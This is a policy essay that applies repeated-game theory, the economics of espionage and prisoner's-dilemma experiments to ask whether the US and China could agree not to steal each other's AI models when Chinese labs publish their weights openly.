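# Unequal exposure to theft between closed American and open-weight Chinese AI

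## Mutual restraint on AI theft and the role of hostages

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and companies in each country hold technology that the other could benefit from copying. The two countries might reach an understanding, written or tacit, in which each refrains from stealing because the other does. No court can award damages if a sovereign state breaks such an understanding, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government will comply only while it gains more from complying than from stealing. The threat of retaliation in kind could provide that incentive, because a government that steals would have to expect its rival to steal back.

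In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the two governments had announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue for November, after a summit in Washington in September 2026. A promise not to steal would go well beyond either, and there is a particular reason to doubt that it would hold. The leading American labs keep their best models private, while many Chinese labs release theirs for anyone to download, so an American threat to steal in return may do little to deter China.

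### Weights, and the two ways of releasing a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes its answers from a huge set of numbers called model weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. NTIA's *Glossary*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, a definition taken from a 2023 executive order. RAND, an American research institute that has studied how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission.

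A single AI project produces several sets of weights. NTIA lists the pre-trained weights, checkpoints from partway through training, and the weights of fine-tuned versions, which are trained further for some purpose. A lab that publishes a model may release only one of these sets.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an API. A customer's program sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without receiving the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. OpenAI said it offered access by API so that weights, source code and other sensitive information would "remain controlled".

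The developer of an open-weight model offers its weights for download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that whoever downloads a weight file can copy it, run it on private machines and keep it forever. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats closed and open release as regions on a single scale, with one sharp break where the weights are released and the developer can no longer recall them. Openness still has limits, since many developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

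The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed American models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a common index on December 3, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American lab Anthropic, scored 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate close to Raschka's figure for Kimi.

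### What a copy costs the owner

A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The owner can still run it, sell access to it and build on it, but loses the advantage of being the only one who has it.

For a company, that advantage is mostly money, because a closed lab can charge high prices only while customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's worry that if open models stay close enough to the best closed ones at a fraction of the cost, models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. That worry concerns lawful competition, but a stolen copy on the open market would do the same damage sooner. A copy that the thief used in secret would mainly harm the owner's government, which might go on believing in a lead (in cyber operations,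 for instance) that no longer existed.

Raschka's lag roughly measures how much exclusivity theft could destroy. If Chinese labs would match today's best public American model in about three months anyway, stealing its weights would get them there about three months sooner. The figure could be too low for unreleased American models, since Raschka can measure only public ones.

A lab that publishes its weights deliberately gives up exclusive control of them and seeks its income elsewhere. According to Sharma, Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3. An American agency that stole the K3 weights from Moonshot's servers would get a file it could have downloaded. However, a model is still exclusive to its maker until it is released, and Sharma argues that countries building on Chinese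 models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have.

### Weights, research secrets and distillation

Public argument about AI theft runs together three acts that differ in method and in what the taker ends up with.

Stealing a model's weights means copying the file that contains them from the computers of the developer or a cloud partner, by hacking or with an insider's help. RAND's researchers identified about 40 ways to attempt this, by VentureBeat's count. The thief immediately has a finished model and needs only the machines to run it, but the file doesn't show how to build the next model.

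Those instructions are among a lab's research secrets: the training code, the data and how the lab selected it, the methods that worked and the expensive ones that failed. A thief who takes these still has to train a model, which needs chips, staff and time. The gain may last longer, though, because the thief can use a good method in every later model. An American spy in China could steal such secrets too, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal how the lab trained it.

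Distillation can transfer some of a model's capability without anyone stealing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". In practice, a developer sends the stronger model many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate in general. Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese labs was that they gained access through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Whether that amounts to theft is disputed, and Fortune (2026) covered the charge as a question of where standard industry practice begins.

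An understanding against theft would clearly cover weights and research secrets, since in both cases someone takes what the owner has kept hidden. Distillation through a paid account, within the seller's terms, would not be theft, because it uses a service the seller chose to offer. Distillation through false accounts is less clear, and the two governments would have to state whether it counted. American labs would see little value in an agreement that left it out, but including it would make Beijing responsible for how private Chinese companies sign up for a commercial service.

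There is a practical argument for including distillation in the bargain. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties often cannot see whether a promise has been kept, and may have to base the bargain on something they can see, even if it is not what they care about. One of his examples is an employer who treats a set loss of inventory as evidence of theft. A company that sells access to a model can count suspicious accounts and exchanges, as Anthropic did, whereas a well-executed copy of a weight file may leave nothing to count. Distillation may therefore be the easiest act to police, even though it has the weakest claim to being called theft.

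### Hostages

Suppose a man borrows his neighbour's ladder and leaves his drill with her until he returns it. She does not have to trust him, because he knows that if he keeps the ladder, she will keep the drill. The drill is a hostage, meaning something he values and would lose if he broke his word. It stops working as a hostage if it breaks or if a nearby shop gives away the same drill.

Schelling took the idea from old diplomacy, in which kings sent their children to live at an enemy's court. He thought it worth reviving for adversaries who distrust each other and have no legal recourse, though he admitted that a precise definition was "a little difficult". He also saw that hostages need not change hands. In the nuclear standoff, each side could kill the other's civilians while they stayed at home, and he described this balance of terror as a modern version of the exchange of hostages.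 Technological secrets work in much the same way. Anthropic's weights stay on servers it controls, but they serve as a hostage for American good behaviour to the extent that Chinese hackers could steal them. A secret can therefore fail as a hostage if its owner has published it, leaving nothing to lose, or has protected it so well that the other side can't credibly threaten to steal it.

Two of Schelling's warnings apply to AI theft. The first is that a king who sends his daughter abroad as a hostage may not be able to convince his enemy that he is fond of her, because neither side can observe the other's values. The US government would be similarly unsure how much the Chinese government minds when a private Chinese lab loses a secret. The second is that a threat of punishment deters only if it comes with a believable promise not to punish those who comply. Most of the reprisals Schelling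 wrote about hurt the side that carries them out, which makes the threats hard to believe. Stealing back is profitable, so the threat is easy to believe but the promise not to steal is hard to believe. A government that expects American spies to take its secrets in any case loses nothing by stealing first.

One side can also give a hostage without receiving one. Schelling's example is a narcotics ring that employs only addicts, and on surprise attack he thought a one-sided promise was often better than none. But a one-sided hostage restrains only the party that gave it. If American labs have secrets worth stealing and Chinese labs have none, only the United States has a reason to hold back.

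### The argument as premises

The case against no-theft reciprocity runs as follows.

1. Each state's restraint rests on its fear of retaliation in kind. (Partly logic, partly fact.)
2. Nobody can steal weights that their owner has already published. (Logic.)
3. Chinese labs publish their weights and American labs do not. (Fact.)
4. So China has no retaliation in kind to fear, and no reason for restraint. (Conclusion.)

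The opening premise contains two claims. The first is that a promise without an enforcer needs some penalty behind it. This is a point of logic, at least for governments that weigh losses against gains, though the exact condition depends on how often the two sides interact and how much they care about the future. The second is that the penalty has to be theft, which is an empirical claim and a doubtful one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses to the theft of model weights, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It also describes the lack of a clear posture as a significant gap in American strategy. Other penalties are therefore possible, but Washington has not yet firmly committed to using them in response to theft.

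Published weights cannot be stolen, almost by definition, but this holds only from the day of publication. Kimi K3's weights could have been stolen during the eleven days between its announcement and their release, and for however long Moonshot had the finished model before that. A thief would have gained little by taking them so late, but could gain more from stealing a model that is still many months from release or that its developer has decided not to release.

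American labs tend to keep their weights closed and Chinese labs tend to publish theirs, but this is only a tendency. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released those of Ergo on December 1, 2026. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found a wide range of Chinese developers publishing weights, including Baidu, which had earlier pursued a closed strategy. It also warns that the Chinese government's support for open release may not last, and Sharma cites reports that Beijing is weighing export controls on the weights of its labs' most advanced models. If China closed its models, for whatever reason, it would give the United States hostages.

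Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that China has nothing to lose. That conclusion depends on another factual premise, usually unstated, that China has nothing worth stealing except its published weights. This would be false if Chinese labs held unreleased models, training data or methods that American labs would want. The more of these they hold, the more the conclusion weakens to "China has less to lose", which is much easier to believe. Even the weaker conclusion would leave a problem, because a hostage deters theft only when it is worth more to its owner than the prize is to the thief, and the leader's secrets are normally the bigger prize.

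## Formal models of restraint when only one side can be robbed

To deter theft, a hostage must be worth more to its owner than the prize is to the thief. How much more depends on how soon punishment follows the theft and how much the thief cares about the future. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives an exact answer for a simple case.

### The condition for restraint

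In a repeated game, two states face each other over a long series of periods with no known end. In every period, each state either steals from the other or refrains. A state that steals gains g, and its victim loses l. A state that neither steals nor suffers a theft gets zero. Neither state sees the other's choice until the period ends, so the first theft always succeeds before the victim can respond.

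Governments usually prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how patient a government is, with higher values meaning more patience. A government with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next period as much as 9 today, and a payoff of 10 two periods away as much as 8.1 today.

If the two states met only once, both would steal, because theft adds g to a state's payoff whatever the other state does. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to punish theft. Under a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger, each state refrains as long as nobody has stolen, but after any theft both steal in every later period.

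A state that keeps its word under this rule gets zero for ever. A state that breaks it gains g today and in every later period, because it goes on stealing. From the next period onwards it also loses l each time, because its rival is stealing too. One unit per period starting today is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, and one unit per period starting next period is worth δ/(1 − δ). Theft therefore brings in g/(1 − δ) and costs δl/(1 − δ). The two fractions have the same denominator, so restraint pays whenever

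δl ≥ g.

Both letters refer to the same state. For China, g is what China would gain by stealing American technology and l is what China would lose if Americans stole Chinese technology. China's condition does not include the damage that Chinese theft does to American labs, however large that damage is. The American government has its own condition, with its own g and l, and an understanding lasts only if both conditions hold.

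Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's g is 10, its l is 12 and its δ is 0.9. Then δl is 10.8, which exceeds 10, so China refrains. If China stole anyway, it would gain 10 today and then lose a net 2 in every later period (10 gained, 12 lost). Those losses add up to 18 in today's terms, so China would end up 8 worse off than if it had kept its word.

Even here, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each state expects the other to steal regardless, stealing is the best response for both, and the understanding never forms.

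### What open release does to the condition

Suppose that Chinese labs publish most of what American spies would have wanted, so that China's l falls from 12 to 2.4. China's gain from stealing is still 10, because American labs have published nothing more. The left side of the condition drops to 2.16, far below 10. If China steals and both sides then steal from each other forever, the present value to China is 78.4, compared with zero for restraint.

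Patience cannot sustain cooperation here, although it can in standard repeated games. Because δ is below 1, δl cannot exceed l, so the condition fails for every δ if l is smaller than g. China would gain 7.6 per period if both sides stole, so threatening to steal back would not deter it. With l at zero, the condition requires 0 ≥ g, which is false whenever there is anything worth taking. Patience then makes theft more attractive, because a patient government puts more weight on future proceeds. The stream of stolen gains is worth 100 at a δ of 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.99.

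This can happen even if China does not publish everything. In the example, restraint fails once l drops below 11.1, so open release has to remove only about 7 percent of China's potential loss. That percentage depends on how far l started above the threshold. More generally, the threshold is near g rather than near zero, so a China with a fair amount still to lose could be as hard to deter as one with nothing to lose.

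The American condition would hold easily. If the United States could gain 2 by stealing from China and would lose 12 per period to Chinese theft, its δl would be 10.8, more than five times the gain.

### Adding an outside penalty

A thief may have other things to fear besides theft. Suppose that after a Chinese theft the United States also imposes some other cost on China, s, in every later period. China's condition becomes

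δ(l + s) ≥ g,

so the penalty has to be at least g/δ − l. With l at 2.4, that comes to about 8.7 per period. With l at zero it is about 11.1. When l was 12 no penalty was necessary. Open release removed 9.6 from China's potential loss, of which roughly 0.9 was spare, and the penalty has to make up the rest.

The calculation assumes that China believes the penalty will come, but penalties such as trade sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them as well. Suppose the sanctions cost the United States 5 per period. Once the theft has happened, they will not bring the secret back, and under the grim trigger China will go on stealing with or without them. The United States would therefore be better off letting them lapse. China can foresee this, disregard the threat and steal. Retaliation in kind avoids this problem when there is something worth taking, because the retaliator profits from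 it.

The threat of a temporary penalty is easier to believe. Assume that the United States imposes sanctions for one period, after which both states return to restraint, and that failing to impose them would convince China that it could steal freely. If the United States loses 12 per period to Chinese theft, it does better to lose 5 once and stop the theft. The size of the penalty doesn't change, because China now gains 10 once and incurs l and s once. If China steals again while under sanctions, it faces another period of them. The threat deters China only if China believes that the Americans will see the matter this way.

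The same requirement appears in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models two AI powers that agree to pause development. A country that catches the other advancing in secret can respond only by restarting its own development, which is expensive and raises the risk of catastrophe. In this model, the threat to restart works only if recovering the lost position is worth that cost and risk.

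There is a further reason for doubt when two countries gain a lot from good relations. *Spies in a Barrel* (bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024) models two states that spy on each other indefinitely. Each state has a case officer, who decides how aggressively to spy, and an executive, who sometimes catches the other side's spies. More aggressive spying is more likely to be detected. An executive who catches a spy can end the operation, which also ends normal relations, or ignore it and keep the benefits of those relations. In the model, executives tolerate spying up to a tacit threshold, and are more willing to do so the more the two states have to gain from getting along. One of the paper's examples is a government that overlooks the theft of trade secrets to keep trading.

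For AI, this means heavy trade between the United States and China gives Washington both a powerful penalty and a strong reason not to use it. The result could be moderate theft that both governments pretend not to notice. That would still be a kind of mutual restraint, but much weaker than a promise not to steal.

### Linking AI to trade

A penalty can also come from another arrangement that has more enforcement than it needs. The standard model of this comes from the study of price-fixing. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines whether firms find it easier to keep prices high when they compete in several markets.

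Two firms that sell in the same two cities would both like to keep prices up, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and only the threat of a price war restrains them. If that threat is stronger than necessary in one city, where a price war would be very painful, and too weak in the other, firms that treat the cities separately will collude in the first and compete in the second. They can do better by agreeing that undercutting in either city will start a price war in both. A firm that cheats will then cheat in both cities, since the punishment is the same either way, so it has to compare its total gain with its total loss. Economists call this pooling the incentive constraints, and Neubauer (1999) describes the result as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to the other.

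Pooling threats across markets helps only when the threat in one market is stronger than it needs to be, so that the excess can make up for a weak threat in another. Neubauer notes that pooling has no effect when the firms and the markets are identical, because combining two threats that are each too weak doesn't make them strong enough.

AI and trade could correspond to the two cities. Suppose, as an extreme case, that China has no AI secrets to lose, and that in trade it could gain 2 per period by breaking its commitments (for example, by raising barriers against American goods) but would lose 15 per period if the United States did the same. As before, δ is 0.9.

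| Arrangement | China's gain from breaking it (g) | China's later loss per period (l) | δl | Does China comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Trade alone | 2 | 15 | 13.5 | Yes |
| AI and trade linked | 12 | 15 | 13.5 | Yes |

Trade has slack of 11.5, which more than covers the shortfall of 10 in AI. If the two governments agree that a breach in either field ends cooperation in both, China complies in both.

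The threat is also somewhat easier to believe than the threat of an ordinary sanction. Once trade cooperation has collapsed, each government gains 2 by keeping its barriers up while the other does, so neither has to act against its immediate interest. But both would be better off if they dropped the dispute and resumed trade, and China might count on that.

Linkage puts the trade arrangement at risk. Without the link, China would keep its trade commitments even if its potential loss from a trade breakdown fell from 15 to 2.3. With the link, it would keep them only if that loss were at least 13.3. If China found other customers and the loss fell to 13, it would gain by breaking both arrangements together, and the United States would lose a trade arrangement that was safe without the link. Two fully informed governments could foresee this and drop the link in time, but real governments might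 find out too late.

Linking AI to trade also makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose criminals steal an American model and Washington wrongly blames Beijing. The two countries would lose their understanding about AI, and if it were linked to trade, the collapse of trade would also leave China 13 worse off per period (15 lost, 2 gained) and the United States worse off too. Governments also may not fully control the people who steal. In bin Oslan and Johnson's model, case officers act at their own discretion, and executives cannot hold them to a preferred level of effort. Under a grim trigger covering both fields, one overzealous agency could end both arrangements.

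### Secrets the other side does not want

So far l has been a single number, but a secret can be worth different amounts to its owner and to a thief. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson worked out which value matters when companies do business with each other.

Williamson considered a buyer who orders goods that the supplier can make cheaply only by investing in specialised equipment. The supplier fears that the buyer will cancel once the equipment is in place. The buyer can reassure the supplier by posting a hostage, which the buyer forfeits if it cancels. In Williamson's fuller treatment in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the buyer values the hostage at h and the supplier values it at αh, where α is from 0 to 1.

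Suppose the price of the goods is 40 and h is 10. By the delivery date the goods are worth only 35 to the buyer. The buyer still accepts them, because accepting loses 5 while refusing loses the hostage, worth 10. In general the buyer takes delivery whenever the goods are worth more than the price minus h. The hostage's value to the supplier doesn't affect that decision, but it does affect the price, because a supplier who can use a forfeited hostage gets some compensation for cancelled orders and can charge less.

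Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, reached the same conclusion in an even simpler game, in which one person decides whether to trust another, who could abuse that trust. A hostage secures trust if it is worth more to the giver than the gain from cheating, even if it is worthless to everyone else.

A hostage can work better if it is worthless to the party holding it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes a man who orders rice for delivery next month and has to convince the seller that he will accept it. If he leaves a cash deposit, the seller may be tempted to keep it and sell the rice to someone else, but the seller would gain nothing by keeping the man's eldest son. Williamson makes the same point with a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one away as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because her host is less likely to look for an excuse to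 keep her.

A Chinese secret can serve as a hostage if Beijing would mind having it stolen, even if American labs don't want it. They may have little use for a method of training large models on Chinese-made chips, for example, or for the rules a Chinese chatbot follows on politically sensitive questions. China could still suffer if the United States stole and published them, since competitors might copy the method and the rules might embarrass the government. A survey of only the Chinese secrets that American labs want could therefore underestimate how much China has to lose.

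Williamson's commercial setting partly hides a weakness in the threat to publish a rival's secret. A contract can transfer a forfeited hostage to the supplier, but a state has to steal the secret and then choose to publish it. If the secret is useless to the United States, the operation costs money and brings in nothing, so the threat is weak for the same reason as a threat of costly sanctions. Friedman tells of the English baron John Marshal, who gave King Stephen his son as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle. When Marshal broke the promise, Stephen threatened to kill the boy but had nothing to gain by doing it, and the boy survived.

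The best hostage is therefore a secret that American spies would find worth the trouble of stealing, but not so valuable that they would steal it despite the understanding. The range of such secrets may be wide. In the earlier example, the United States has 12 per period to lose, so it would leave alone a Chinese secret worth less than 10.8 to it. The American stake in the understanding makes an American promise believable even when the Chinese secret is tempting.

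### Economists' models of espionage

The condition δl ≥ g treats theft as a simple transfer of advantage. Economists who have modelled industrial espionage in more detail get less clear-cut results. Whitney and Gaisford began with a 1996 paper, *Economic Espionage as Strategic Trade Policy*, whose title groups spying with subsidies and other tools that governments use to help their own firms against foreign rivals.

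In their later model, *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (1999), Whitney and Gaisford found that a spying country gains because its firms save on costs and improve their strategic position against competitors. The spying country typically ends up better off even when the target country spends money on counter-espionage. They also found that if two producing countries spy on each other, both may benefit, because espionage transfers technology in each direction. Consumers generally benefit too.

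If that holds for AI, retaliation in kind deters nobody, even between two countries with closed models. A state that gains more from stealing than it loses from being robbed has g above l, so the condition fails for the same reason it fails after open release. Whitney and Gaisford present mutual gain as a possibility, not a general rule. Mutual gain seems less likely when the two countries are military rivals, since each would count the other's progress as a loss.

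*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms. China benefited in 80 percent of them. Revenue and research spending at the robbed firms fell by about 40 percent within five years. Firms where the attempted theft failed showed no decline, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. One of these firms was Valspar, a paint company whose technical director downloaded trade secrets for a competitor but was arrested before he could deliver them.

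Kao and Tadepalli also found that American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40 percent over ten years, though they consider this result less certain. Chinese exports did not grow by taking a larger share of the world market. Taken at face value, these findings mean the thieves gained little even though the victims lost a lot, which would put g well below the 10 in the example. With l at 2.4, China would refrain if its g were 2.16 or less.

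This evidence is a weak guide to AI theft. Exports are a poor measure of what a government might gain from a frontier AI model, which it could use for cyber operations or military planning. The losses were also concentrated in industries with low research spending, where an established technology stayed valuable for years, whereas AI tends to have high research spending and models that lose value quickly. The data cover only American victims, so they provide no estimate of what a Chinese firm would lose to American spies, which China's condition requires.

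Losing exclusivity may also hurt less in AI than the paint industry would suggest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that use of both open-weight and closed models grew after the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a strong model that anyone could download. Many customers kept paying several times the open-model price for closed ones, partly because switching is costly. That episode involved lawful competition, but it suggests that a rival with similar technology need not ruin the owner. If the same is true of Chinese labs, China's l is lower still, and stealing from those labs would do little to punish them.

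*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) comes closer to how AI labs work. It models innovation as two stages, a breakthrough followed by a finished invention. Only the finished invention can be patented, so the breakthrough has to be protected by secrecy. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights still keeps research secrets, which correspond to the breakthrough. A model of theft that covers only finished products would therefore set China's l too low.

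### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple game assumes that a thief can steal something equally valuable in every period, that the victim finds out promptly, and that both governments know the values of g and l. Each assumption is doubtful for AI, and relaxing them changes the result in different directions.

Stolen models go out of date quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent within a year, mostly because rivals released better models. The market was growing about twelvefold a year, so a typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned nearly as much money as before. But its standing relative to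 newer models collapsed, and that standing matters most to a government trying to keep up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next models lasts longer, losing around 40 to 50 percent of its value in a year.

This matters if a victim can prevent further thefts after the first. Suppose each period is three months long. China steals once, and American labs then shut Chinese hackers out while American spies keep taking Chinese secrets worth 2.4 per period. China loses 21.6 in today's terms from that retaliation. If China stole a set of weights worth 10 in the first period, and their value halved every period after that, the theft would be worth about 18, so China would refrain. If it stole research methods with the same starting value that lost half their value in a year, the theft would be worth about 41, and China would steal. Having a few Chinese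 secrets exposed to American theft might therefore protect American weights but not American research methods, and if l were zero, neither would be protected.

That argument assumes that labs can sharply improve their security after a theft but have not done so before it. The effects of security measures are also hard to predict. *Economic Espionage* (Grabiszewski and Minor, 2019) found that stronger counter-espionage can reduce foreign theft and encourage domestic research, but that under some conditions it increases theft and discourages research.

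Slow discovery weakens restraint between any two states, regardless of what they publish, because the thief discounts the loss from retaliation for each period of delay. In the original example, China had 12 to lose and refrained. If periods last three months and the United States takes a year to notice and respond, the discounted loss falls from 10.8 to 7.9, and China steals. An understanding not to steal would fail if neither side could detect theft, even if both had the same amount to lose from retaliation.

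Governments also do not know each other's values. In the original example, restraint holds if China's g is 10 and fails if it is 11, and no American analyst could measure the difference. Beijing has a reason to understate its g if it wants Washington to trust it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage in AI tries to convince its rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The rival may attack first if it is not convinced. Only the first state knows whether it would be restrained, so it has to rely on signals. Assurances alone are not enough, because an unrestrained state could give them just as easily.

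The values also change over time. In Gan's model both countries pause AI development, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret advance would take less and less time. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that broke it two years later would need only 5.74. In Gan's example the agreement holds through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring makes it last through month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a no-theft understanding could similarly break down over time if China's labs published more each year.

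It could also become easier to keep. Gan assumes that a follower benefits from the leader's knowledge in proportion to the gap between them. If theft works the same way, China's g will fall as its labs approach the American frontier. Its l may rise over the same period, because American labs would find more worth stealing in China, provided that Chinese labs kept some of it secret.

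## Laboratory experiments on hostages, unequal stakes and linked games

In the formal models, governments compare gains with losses and act on the result. Economists test whether people behave this way by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games with the same structure.

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The earlier game of theft and restraint has the same structure whenever each state's l exceeds its g. Each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

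In repeated play, future earnings from cooperation serve as the hostage. Experimenters can vary its value by changing the payoffs or the chance of another round, which corresponds to δ. The players never choose to hand this hostage over, so the experiments can't show whether the act of offering one builds trust. Raub discusses this signalling effect as an extension of the basic model.

### Cooperation when punishment is too weak

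For *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (2023), Bland, Bochet and colleagues recruited 770 students in the United States and Spain, who earned about $18 on average. Each student played ten matches, usually against different people, and a die roll after every round decided whether the match continued. In one version, each player got 9 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. Defecting on a cooperator therefore gained a player 1 point immediately but lost them 6 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

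With a 10 percent chance of another round, the expected future loss from defecting was about two-thirds of a point, so a purely selfish player had no reason to cooperate. Students still cooperated in 40 percent of first rounds. The cooperation rate was just 11 percent in a version with a stronger temptation to defect, where mutual cooperation earned only 6 points and a player who defected gained 4 points but lost 3 in each later round.

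People also cooperate when they know when the game will end. In theory they should not, because nothing deters defection in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had 54 students in Bonn play 40 rounds with the same partner. Students with equal payoffs cooperated 59 percent of the time in one version and 70 percent in another, and cooperation collapsed only in the last few rounds.

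Some of this restraint comes from concern for the other player. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, ran eight games in which one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when they would gain little by defecting, as the models predict, but also when the first mover would lose a lot. The condition δl ≥ g does not account for that second motive. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* found that groups of only prosocial people could sustain high levels of cooperation.

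This kind of goodwill fades as the end of a relationship approaches. In *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021), students played three guaranteed rounds together, then had a 10 percent chance of continuing after each round. In a game with little temptation to defect, both players cooperated in roughly 30 percent of all rounds but only 9 percent of final ones. A government that expected the AI race to be settled soon would have a similar reason to stop holding back.

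### Unequal stakes

Bland and colleagues also tested an unequal game in which mutual cooperation paid 9 points to one player and 6 to the other. All other payoffs stayed the same. The advantaged player thus had exactly the incentives of someone in the 9-point game, and the disadvantaged player had those of someone in the 6-point game. In a further version, the two players swapped roles every round. These are the results with an 80 percent chance of another round:

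| Points from mutual cooperation | Lowest δ at which selfish players can sustain cooperation | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 0.14 | 70% |
| 9 and 6, swapping roles | 0.44 | 50% |
| 6 each | 0.57 | 34% |
| 9 and 6, fixed roles | 0.57 | 32% |

The unequal game with fixed roles produced no more cooperation than the game in which both players had weak incentives. The advantaged players must have cooperated less than students with identical payoffs in the equal game, who cooperated 70 percent of the time. Average cooperation was 32 percent, so the advantaged players cooperated at most 64 percent of the time, even if the disadvantaged ones never did. If the disadvantaged players cooperated about as often as people in the 6-point game, the advantaged ones cooperated only about 30 percent of the time, presumably because they expected their partners to defect. The United States,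 which has a great deal to lose from mutual theft, could likewise steal because it doubted that China would refrain.

The table also shows that meeting the condition for restraint does not guarantee cooperation. A δ of 0.8 was above the minimum in all four versions, yet cooperation ranged from 32 to 70 percent and was higher where δ exceeded the minimum by more. In the earlier numerical example, an outside penalty of about 8.7 per period was just enough to make restraint worthwhile for China. On this evidence, Washington would want a penalty well above that.

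Players cooperated more when they swapped roles, since each could expect a turn at the better payoff. Two countries that expected the technological lead to change hands would be in a roughly similar position.

Bland and colleagues concluded that inequality did no harm in itself and that what mattered was the weaker player's incentive. The Bonn experiment suggests that inequality itself can do harm. It included two equal games, which were identical except that every payoff in one was two-thirds of the payoff in the other. In the larger game, mutual cooperation paid 12 each, mutual defection paid 6 each, and a lone defector got 18 while the partner got nothing. The unequal game gave one player the larger payoffs and the other the smaller ones. Each player's temptation to defect was the same in proportion to the penalty as in the equal games, but cooperation fell to 39 percent.

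Disadvantaged players broke off cooperation more often, defecting alone after a round of mutual cooperation nine times, compared with twice for advantaged players. Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that disadvantaged players saw an occasional defection as fair redress, and that their partners were more willing to tolerate it. The second idea has little support in the counts, because advantaged players answered a lone defection with one of their own in 51 of 65 cases. Both players could have averaged 9 points per round if the disadvantaged player had defected every fourth round and the other had always cooperated, but no pair managed this. One pair settled into taking turns to defect, which earned both players less than steady cooperation would have.

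A Chinese government that felt it gained less from a no-theft understanding might similarly feel entitled to a little theft. But the Bonn result is weaker than Bland and colleagues' result. It rests on nine unequal pairs, and when they are compared with only the larger equal game, the difference could be due to chance. Bland and colleagues had 110 students in each version, but they looked mainly at first-round choices and so would have missed some of the resentment that builds up during play.

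Having players move in turn can offset some of the cooperation lost to unequal payoffs. *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2006) also found less cooperation with unequal payoffs when both players moved at once. When they moved in turn, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first. *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games* reports that letting one player see the other's move raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. When the incentives were very weak, cooperation stayed very low whether or not the move was visible. A visible first step by China might therefore help if China still had a fair amount to lose, but not if it had almost nothing to lose.

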